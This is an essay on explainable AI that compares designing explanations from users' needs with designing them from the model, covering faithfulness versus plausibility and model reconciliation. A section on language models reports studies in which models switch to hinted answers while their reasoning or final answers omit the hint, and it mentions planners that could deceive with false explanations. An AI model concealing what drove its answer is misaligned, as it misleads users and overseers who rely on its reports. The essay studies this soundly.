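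Miller explains this through the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. What is relevant depends on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain to another person why George had done it. Participants talked about the circumstances of the fight to people who already knew about George, and about George to people who already knew the circumstances. In the same way, a helpful explanation would tell the applicant, who knows their own income but perhaps not the rule, that only a high income could have changed the result. It would tell the bank's manager, who knows the rule, what the applicant's income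 was.

People are also dissatisfied with explanations that give a statistic but no cause. Miller imagines a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam, and a teacher who answers that most students got about 50%. A bank would be giving a similar answer if it told an applicant that it refuses most people like them.

These findings describe what people do, which is not always good for them. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Participants tended to choose the single disease unless the figures made the combination much more likely. A system that chose explanations the same way would satisfy its users but would sometimes be wrong. Miller writes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when it leads them to act in some positive way. That is hard to reconcile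 with Grice's rule about saying only what one believes.

### How much a short explanation leaves out

If people want only one or two causes, a short and simple explanation might work best. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* with 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant listened to up to eight songs that a program had recommended, read explanations on paper, and told a researcher why they thought the program had chosen each song.

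The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is, which is close to faithfulness, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. The program picked songs using 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed some of these trees, the moderately sound ones showed one simpler tree that imitated them, and the least sound showed a tree with a single feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations added information such as a diagram of the whole process and the names of more listeners with similar tastes.

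Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the program from the number of correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from people who had received the soundest and most complete explanations, and most people with middling explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the middling ones to work best. Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst mental models. Complete but unsound explanations led to the second-best mental models on average, but the people who read them trusted them least. One of these readers could not understand why the program kept returning to loudness.

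The experiment had only four or five people in each group, so it can't settle the matter. It also lasted up to two hours, and few loan applicants would study a refusal for that long. But it shows why Miller's findings about selection need care. One well-chosen cause may satisfy a person who has asked one question but still leave them with a poor idea of how the system works. Miller cites three principles that Kulesza and others drew from related work: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. He points out that the first two conflict with the third.

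### Collecting the questions first

Designers can collect questions from the users of a particular product and then look for techniques that can answer them. This is more direct than starting from findings about people in general, which don't show what those users want to know.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, prepared the ground for this at IBM. (This is Sarah Miller, not Tim.) They started with existing explanation techniques and worked out which questions each could answer. This gave them a "question bank" with nine categories:

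- how the model works overall
- why it made this prediction
- why it did not make a different one
- what would happen if the input changed
- what it would take to get a different prediction
- what could change without affecting the prediction
- what data the model learned from
- what kind of output it gives
- how well it performs

They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products and asked what users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted the categories. Of the other 46, 22 applied only to a particular product, but the rest included several new types. Users wanted to know how the system would change over time and what other people's experience with it had been. Some asked what a term meant, as Swartout's user needed to do.

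Liao and colleagues suggest a design process based on the question bank. The designer interviews users to find their main question and what a useful answer would have to include. The designer and a data scientist then choose one of the techniques listed in the bank for that question and adapt its output until it meets the users' requirements. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) develops this into a fuller method in which user questions also guide the evaluation, and applies it to a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

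At the bank, a designer might learn that most refused applicants want to know what would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation would meet this need by identifying a small change in the input that would change the result. The software would try the possible changes one at a time and report that a high income would have been enough. The designer could then check whether applicants who read this can say what would have led to approval.

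One designer interviewed worked on a tool for managing shop stock. Users could learn from LIME that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was "boot cut", but they would want to know whether a "skinny cut" would do better. Another designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Users can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but a quick phone call may solve a smaller problem.

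However, the interviews also give a reason to be cautious about the bank's answer. The designers ranked questions about why the system had made a prediction highly, but they mentioned only three questions about what would happen if something changed or what it would take to get a different result. Some of them thought explanations that answer these three could be useful, and Liao and colleagues note that people may ask for more of them once they know they exist. But a designer who had only counted questions might never have chosen the explanation that helps the applicant most.

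Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they interviewed designers instead of users, and all the designers worked for one company. Their method also starts less from people than its name suggests, because they based the first version of the question bank on techniques that researchers had already invented. Of the 170 questions, 124 fitted this version, so some technique addresses each of those types of question, but it may not answer them well.

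### What researchers test

Two surveys, nine years apart, suggest that most technical research on explanation pays little attention to people. Miller and colleagues examined the 23 articles on a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They left out one, a review of cognitive science, and judged that 17 of the others were about explainable AI. Of these, 11 cited no social science research on explanation, four cited some, one used it to design an algorithm, and the researchers could not check the last. Only four of the 17 evaluated their work with data from studies of human behaviour.

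Miller and colleagues describe their survey as light and nowhere near comprehensive. Its scoring was also strict. The article that introduced LIME got no points for using social science, although the team behind it had learned how people judge explanations by running several experiments on them. Miller and colleagues praise that work, and add that many researchers will not always need or be able to run such experiments, in which case building on social science is a sensible starting point.

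Moshkovitz and colleagues did a much larger survey for their 2026 position paper. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, about 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, and 11% claimed to include a user study. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability.

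These figures describe what papers claim, not how good the papers are. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but that is little more than one check per type of question, so the error in any single figure is unknown. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they applied the same method to papers from one computer vision conference and one language processing conference in 2025, about 19% of the papers at each reported a user study.

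A method may be useful to people even if no user study has tested it. Miller and colleagues do not demand a user study in every paper, and they accept indirect tests for early-stage methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism at methods that claim to help somebody, and exempt research on the inner workings of models that is only meant to advance scientific understanding. They also want user studies to measure whether people do a task better, since people may find an explanation satisfying even when it does not help them.

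They mainly recommend that researchers put less effort into new methods and more into deciding what explanations are for and how to test them. They discuss three objections. The first is that many existing methods may be so flawed that researchers should discard them and explore new ones rather than build foundations on them. They reply that foundations would consist of clear goals and tests, which new methods need too. The second is that quick, informal methods already help practitioners. The paper's survey gives this some support, since about three quarters of the 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to respond, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

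The third objection is that theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning, where people built working systems long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their systems making better predictions, while explainability has no clear measure of progress. This is their best reply, and it also supports starting from people, because one obvious measure is whether an explanation helps someone do what they are trying to do.

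### Whose needs, and whether people know them

The bank's model has more than one kind of user. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists five common groups with different aims. Each would probably put a different question to the bank:

| Person | Aim | Likely question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find errors and improve the model | Which line of the program adds the last 10 points? |
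| Manager | Check that the model is capable and lawful | How many of the people it approves repay their loans? |
| Loan officer | Make a good decision and trust the model the right amount | Does this applicant have savings that the model ignores? |
| Applicant | Get a loan or contest the refusal | What would have led to approval? |
| Regulator | Check that the bank treats people fairly and legally | Does an applicant's postcode ever change the result? |

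These aims can conflict. Martens and colleagues point out that regulators and auditors often require rigorous documentation, which may interfere with the simplicity end users want, the trust managers want to build, or the efficiency developers want. A designer who starts from people's needs therefore has to choose whose needs to meet, or produce several explanations.

A developer may need to see the computation itself. To find out why the best applicants score 80 instead of 70, a developer has to see the line that adds 10 points for having both advantages. A trace that would be useless to the applicant is a good explanation for the developer, so starting from the developer's needs means explaining the program's computation. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) adds a group of "theorists", who want to understand neural networks to advance the science of AI, and their needs are similar.

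The complaint that the inmates are running the asylum, with researchers designing explanations for themselves, is weaker because researchers are often the intended audience. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about 62% of respondents intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields, and 29% for non-experts (they could choose more than one group). Researchers who design explanations for people like themselves go wrong only when they give the same explanations to everybody else. That seems to happen, since 44% of respondents reported difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

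A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that people in any of the usual groups may at some point want to assess a model's abilities or biases. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed thought that needs also depend on what the person wants to do with the explanation, how urgent and important the decision is, and how long they have used the system. New users of a product tended to ask about its data and output, and experienced users asked about surprising results. One designer said that as people come to trust a system, their questions go from broad to very specific.

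A more serious difficulty with relying on users' questions is that people can't ask about something they don't suspect. An applicant who has never thought of a hidden postcode rule will ask about income and credit history, and a designer could collect thousands of such questions without learning that the rule exists.

People can also be wrong about what an explanation has told them. Every participant in the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues assumed at some point that the music program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it could use. One participant read the sheet several times, then asked whether the program considered lyrics, and had to read it again to find out that it probably did not. Participants were also bad at telling an inaccurate explanation from an incomplete one. Those who received complete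 but inaccurate explanations rated them low on both accuracy and completeness.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, looked more closely at what people ask when they have little technical knowledge. They interviewed 24 people recruited at a job agency and in an apartment complex where most residents were retired. Each participant had to decide whether an organisation should adopt an AI system, either an algorithm that predicts a person's chances of employment or a health wristband for older people. Participants could ask a researcher whatever they liked for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes with the help of IBM's question bank.

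People who thought the system was risky tended to ask why anyone wanted to use it, and those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Questions about why a system is used are a problem for both starting points, because the reasons are not in its computation. The bank's program can't show whether the bank introduced it to save money or to treat applicants more equally, so a designer who wants to answer such questions has to find out from the organisation.

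Participants became more confident after their questions were answered, but they had trouble judging how much they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else. So a rise in confidence is weak evidence that an explanation has met a need. People's preferences are also an unreliable guide. Schmude and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations to written ones but had difficulty interpreting the visual ones correctly.

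## When a faithful explanation and a convincing one differ

Suppose the bank drafts three refusal letters, shows them to a few hundred applicants, and sends out the one they find most convincing. The bank has tested how applicants react to the letters, but nobody has compared the chosen letter with the model, so it may give a false reason for the refusal.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is, should be kept separate from faithfulness. They criticize many researchers for confusing the two or not saying which one they are measuring. One of their examples is a text generator that learns to explain a model's outputs from explanations written by people. It learns to produce what a person might say, but its explanations may not match what the model did.

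They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That is a little too strong, since someone who can run the bank's model can check whether a high income would have led to approval. But that person is testing the explanation rather than judging how it sounds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation.

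An explanation can help people do a task better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a text classifier's decisions by highlighting parts of the text. The program highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

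Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay person while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

An explanation can be more or less faithful, and more or less convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, because every explanation simplifies. They want researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

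### Four combinations

The bank's model looks only at income and credit history, and it refuses everyone with a low income. An applicant with a low income could receive any of these explanations:

| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Your income is too low." | "A longer credit history would not have helped." |
| **Unfaithful** | "You change jobs too often." | "You applied on a Tuesday." |

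The explanation about Tuesday probably does the least harm. Few applicants will act on it, and some will complain.

The explanation about changing jobs is the most dangerous because the applicant may stay for years in a job they hate to look stable, and has no obvious reason to contest the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If it isn't, the judge may give legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

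The true statement about credit history can do harm because people may not believe it. An applicant who has always heard that lenders care about credit history may ignore the statement. People may also conclude that a good system is a bad one. In an experiment with an image classifier, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*).

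But an unconvincing explanation can also be the most valuable one. If a model relied on a faulty rule about postcodes, a faithful explanation would sound wrong because the rule is wrong, and a designer who rejected that explanation would lose evidence of a fault in the model.

Even an explanation that is both true and convincing can mislead. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for a smaller amount. This is true, but the bank deliberately leaves out that being a man would also have been enough.

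### Misleading and empty explanations

The main objection to starting from the user's needs is that an explanation chosen because people accept it may be false, since their acceptance is not evidence about the model. If the true explanation is unwelcome, choosing the one people like will tend to favour a false one.

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately created a case where a convincing explanation would differ from a faithful one. They began much as a user-centred designer would, by asking 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and most wanted it to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had previously failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

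Next they wrote three explanations of this model, each a set of if–then rules that matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of test cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
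| An explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very large. It appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

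Rules that leave out race can imitate a model that uses it because other facts in the file can stand in for race. In the extreme case, where two facts always go together, a model that uses one will give exactly the same outputs as an explanation that mentions only the other. To reveal the difference, someone has to change only the defendant's race in the file. The model's prediction may change, while the explanation implies that it can't. So an explanation can match nearly all of a model's outputs on real cases and still be unfaithful.

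Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students question the model through an interactive tool, which could show, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and as law students they already knew that race is a likely problem in bail decisions. The tool would be less useful for finding a rule that nobody suspects.

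An explanation may not need content to be convincing. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier if they could go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

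Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group received no explanations. Another received informative ones, for instance that the app used age, weight and height to work out how many calories the mother needed. The third received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

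Two of the ten people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given informative ones. Eight of the people given empty explanations also agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group given explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

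Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically because the groups were so small. Both sets of explanations also claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may be why some people chose the salad. The result for trust is all the more striking because the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place.

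Plausible but unfaithful explanations can raise trust in an AI, but they do not always do so. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also received such explanations, and they were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. People tended to make their own intuitive choices, and a stated reason may have given them something to disagree with.

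### Needing an explanation and approving of it

Someone who starts from the user's needs can reply that the aim is to tell people what they need to know for their task, not to win their approval. The law students had to decide whether to deploy a model, so they needed to know whether it used race. An explanation that left race out failed them, however much they liked it. Usually only a true answer will meet a need of this kind.

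One way to tell the two apart is to ask how the person would react to learning how the bank chose the explanation. An applicant told "Your income is too low" would value the explanation more after learning that the bank had tested it against the model. But an applicant told "You change jobs too often" would be furious to learn that the bank had chosen that explanation because other applicants believed it.

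A designer can start from users' needs and still require explanations to be true, but this takes more work because the designer also has to test the explanations on the model. Interviews and user studies can show which facts about the model people need, but they can't establish those facts. If people can't tell a true explanation from a false one by reading it, their ratings won't expose the false one either.

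### True accounts that nobody can use

A matching objection applies to starting from the computer's model. A bank could publish every weight of a neural network and claim that it has nothing to hide. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that any ordinary program can explain itself in this sense by printing the contents of its memory at every step. The printout would be perfectly faithful, but it would give the public a false sense of transparency, since almost nobody could learn anything from it.

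The problem also affects more readable methods. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays a model's rules next to the results of three feature attribution methods, so that experts can see where the explanations differ. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for identifying influential features, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules to the attributions.

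In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared a faithful-looking explanation with one designed around its readers, using fake product reviews as their subject. They first interviewed ten people who judged reviews while thinking aloud. The participants trusted short, plain reviews and ones that mentioned both good and bad points, but distrusted excessive detail, contradictions and repeated urging to buy.

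The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which decided whether each review was fake and gave reasons based on the cues. They then used a second set of instructions to have it rewrite the reasons for shoppers. One reviewer, for example, calls the product a Christmas present for a daughter and later a birthday present for a son, and the explanation lists this contradiction as a red flag. The alternative was a common kind of explanation that highlights the words that most influenced a classifier.

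A group of 166 online shoppers compared the two explanations for six reviews on a scale from −2 (the highlighting was much better) to +2 (the written explanation was much better). On average, they rated the written explanations better on all six qualities measured: 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for being understandable, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for requiring less mental effort. One participant could not work out what connected all the highlighted words.

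This is good evidence that shoppers dislike highlighted words as an explanation. However, the six results overlap. Satisfaction and understandability, for instance, were almost perfectly correlated, so people may mostly have been reporting a general impression.

The study is much weaker evidence that the written explanations described a classifier accurately. The researchers told ChatGPT to write something "convincing" and did not intend it to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The highlighting came from a different classifier, so the two explanations described different systems. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not show whether its explanations would have convinced shoppers of a wrong classification. Naveed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness or whether shoppers became better at spotting fakes.

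They acknowledge most of this, and describe a dilemma between faithful explanations that people can't understand and understandable ones that may not be true of the model. Their participants' comments suggest that the dilemma is more serious for some questions than for others. People read the explanations as answering both why the AI had called the review fake and why the review was fake. A shopper can check the second answer by reading the review, because the contradiction about the presents is there whether or not the classifier used it.

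### Language models that explain themselves

ChatGPT's reasons in that study were self-explanations, meaning that the system explained its own answers. A language model can explain almost any answer it gives, in clear prose and at whatever level the reader wants. If these explanations were faithful, they would satisfy both those who start from the model and those who start from the user's needs.

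Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a language model's explanation of its own answer is usually faithful. They argue that the model has no access to the internal process behind its answer, and produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. And developers train these models to be coherent and helpful, which makes their text convincing whether or not it is accurate. They cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

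Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, even though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

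Young ran a larger test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

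These figures are higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models' reasoning has become more faithful. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and Young's figure of 74.8% was nearly twice Chen's. Young suggests that the hints in the new study were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. Scoring Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Any single percentage is therefore an uncertain measure of how faithful a model's reasoning is.

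Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is the part many users read. A rough keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but the answers may omit it simply because they are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn what changed it.

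Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Using three small models, they confirmed that at least 80% of explanations fail the hint test. They then applied other tests to the failed explanations, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

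When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains of thought sampled for the same question. The other two models stayed below 50%. With other kinds of hint, sampling more chains of thought made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But this does little to help a user who sees only one explanation, not sixteen. The bank's explanation was also incomplete, because it did not mention gender. An explanation that omits the deciding cause can mislead the reader as badly as a false statement.

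*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. On other tasks, a model may keep writing out reasoning long after its answer is fixed.

Newer work has had more success with a narrower kind of self-explanation, which is easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change, and then checked whether it did. For example, a language model that had refused a loan might raise the applicant's income, and would pass if it then approved the loan. Larger models did better, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Their edits also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, so faithfulness and plausibility improved together. Young, however, found almost no relation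 between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. The two results are compatible, because predicting what would change an answer is a different skill from reporting what produced it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that people should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate. A medical system could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This works for questions about the patient, because the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records, but not for questions about the model. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a model discriminates can't find out from a good argument that an applicant was a bad risk.

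### Whether a plausible story is ever enough

Sheh and Monteath nevertheless think that some uses don't require a true explanation. They distinguish between explanations that come from the decision process and "post-hoc rationalisation", which only has to fit the observed behaviour. They demand the true reason when the explanation is used to investigate accidents or check that a system obeys the law. But when a service robot merely surprises its user, they think a plausible explanation that the user will understand or accept may be better than a true one.

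In one of their examples, a robot takes the long way around a building and, when the user asks why, says that Fred told it to go that way last week. Suppose this is false, and the robot's camera mistakes a glass door for a wall. The story about Fred fits everything the user has seen. But if the user tells the robot to ignore Fred, it will still take the long way, and will surprise the user again at the next glass door.

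Sheh and Monteath say that explanations in this setting should help users understand the robot, feel comfortable with it and make better use of it. A false story can make users comfortable but cannot do the other two. Sheh and Monteath also acknowledge that rationalisations are a poor guide to what a system will do in new situations, and that users may not be able to tell them from the true reasons. Both points count against their own exception. Everyday uses also overlap with serious ones. The camera fault that makes the robot take a detour today may cause an accident tomorrow, and the user who blamed Fred for the detour will not have reported the fault.

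Their claim is more defensible if the robot presents its story as a guess, or if nobody will act on it. They are right that the user doesn't want a printout of the camera's calculations, but a simple explanation can still be true. "The short way looked blocked" leaves out almost everything about how the robot works, yet from it the user knows to go and look at the door.

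## Combining the two starting points, or keeping them apart

"The short way looked blocked" explains the robot's detour well because it supplies the one fact missing from the user's mental model. The user thought the short way was open, but the robot's map showed a wall across it. A designer has to compare the map with the user's beliefs to find this fact, because the map contains thousands of others and studying the user alone would not reveal the wall.

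Some proposals for explainable AI begin with this comparison, so that neither the computer nor the person comes first. A rival proposal is to keep the two starting points apart, with one set of tools for developers and another for users.

### Correcting the user's model

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) discuss systems that search for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. Such a system usually explains its plan in terms of its own model, an approach they call a "soliloquy". They propose that an explanation should instead correct the user's model so that the system's plan is also the best plan under that model.

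Suppose a navigation system sends a delivery van from a depot to a hospital by the ring road. The driver doesn't know that the bridge is closed, and is wrong about two other routes as well:

| Route | Driver's model | System's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 minutes | Closed |
| Tunnel | 15 minutes | Closed |
| Ring road | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Coast road | 40 minutes | Closed |

In the formal definition, a model M contains the possible actions (with their conditions, effects and costs), the starting situation and the goal. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of the system's model (Mᴿ), the user's approximation of it (Mᴴ), and a plan (π\*) that has the lowest cost in the system's model, so that C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ).

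An explanation turns Mᴴ into a corrected model M′. Each correction must either add a fact from the system's model or remove a fact that the system's model lacks. The plan must also look better than it did before:

C(π\*, M′) − C\*(M′) < C(π\*, Mᴴ) − C\*(Mᴴ)

The explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero, which means the user can no longer see a better plan. It is minimally complete if no smaller set of corrections would achieve this.

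At first, the driver thinks the ring road is 10 minutes slower than the bridge. If the system mentions only the bridge closure, the driver will expect to take the tunnel, which still seems 5 minutes faster than the ring road. Mentioning the tunnel closure as well removes the difference. The coast road doesn't matter, because the driver already thinks it is slower. So the minimally complete explanation is "The bridge and the tunnel are closed." A driver who already knew about the tunnel would need to hear only about the bridge. The facts are the same for both drivers, as a designer who starts from the computer would insist, but which facts to mention depends on what each driver already knows.

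*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on this approach, uses a stricter definition that counts only complete explanations. Even a complete explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A user who wonders why the robot tucks in its arm needs only one correction, that it must do so before moving. But if the user later learns that the robot must also crouch, and doesn't know that tucking makes it crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation avoids this problem: moving requires crouching, and tucking makes the robot crouch.

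In tests on standard planning problems, complete explanations were often much shorter than a full list of the differences between the system's model and the human's. In two of the three types of problem, the models differed in ten ways, and one to three corrections were enough. In the third, they differed in five ways, and the explanations needed four or five corrections. For one problem, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. No people took part in these tests. The researchers made each "human" model by deleting random parts of the system's model.

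They also assumed that the system has the user's model, written in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the system can. In practice, a system does not start with a driver's model in this form. A later study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), adds that even a system with a model of the user would find it hard to use well, because people differ in their abilities and preferences. There may also be several shortest explanations. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users can value two theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

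A minimal correction can also leave out what the user most needs. For example, an applicant with a low income and a long credit history might score 40 points, 10 short of the number needed for a loan. The applicant believes that income doesn't count and that a long history adds 30 points, and so expects a score of 50 and an approval. After one correction, that a long history adds only 20 points, the applicant would expect a score of 40 and a refusal. But the applicant still thinks that income is irrelevant, and so doesn't know how to get the loan.

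Sheh and Monteath also call explaining the robot's detour "model reconciliation", but they would allow a plausible story in place of the true reason. The original definition does not allow this, because every correction has to agree with the system's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this requirement, a planner could deceive people with explanations that are false according to its own model.

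But a correction that matches the system's model can still be false. The robot had mistaken a glass door for a wall. If it tells the user that the way is blocked, it replaces the user's true belief with a false one. It would be better to say "My map shows a wall there," because the user can then correct the map. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this kind of negotiation, but their method only computes corrections to the user's model.

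### Choosing examples for a learner

A neural network has no list of facts to compare with a person's beliefs. Bayesian teaching gets round this by choosing examples from which a person is likely to work out what the model does. The idea comes from cognitive science, where Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths had modelled how a teacher who knows a concept chooses examples of it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI with this formula:

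P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ is the fact about the model that the user should come to believe, and x is a possible explanation, such as an example or a set of examples. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a learner who has seen x will believe Θ. P(x) is a starting preference among explanations, which can favour simple ones. The sum is over all available explanations x′. P_T(x | Θ) is the probability that the teacher chooses x. A designer who wants only the best explanation can pick the one with the highest P_T(x | Θ).

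Suppose the bank wants an applicant to learn that income alone decides who gets a loan. The applicant thinks four rules are equally likely: income decides, credit history decides, the bank requires both, or it accepts either. The bank can show the applicant one past case and starts with no preference about which case to show.

| Past case | Rules that fit it | P_L | P_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long history: approved | All four | 1/4 | 1/6 |
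| Low income, short history: refused | All four | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| High income, short history: approved | Income, either | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Low income, long history: refused | Income, both | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The applicant learns nothing from the first two cases in the table, but each of the last two eliminates half the possible rules. If the bank can show two cases, it should show the last two, because only the right rule fits both.

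Which example is best depends on what the applicant already believes. Suppose the applicant is 70% sure that the bank requires both a high income and a long history, and gives each of the other rules a 10% chance. Learning that someone with a high income and a short history was approved still raises the applicant's confidence in the right rule to 50%, but learning that someone with a low income and a long history was refused now raises it to only 12.5%. A bank that misjudged the applicant's beliefs could easily pick the worse example.

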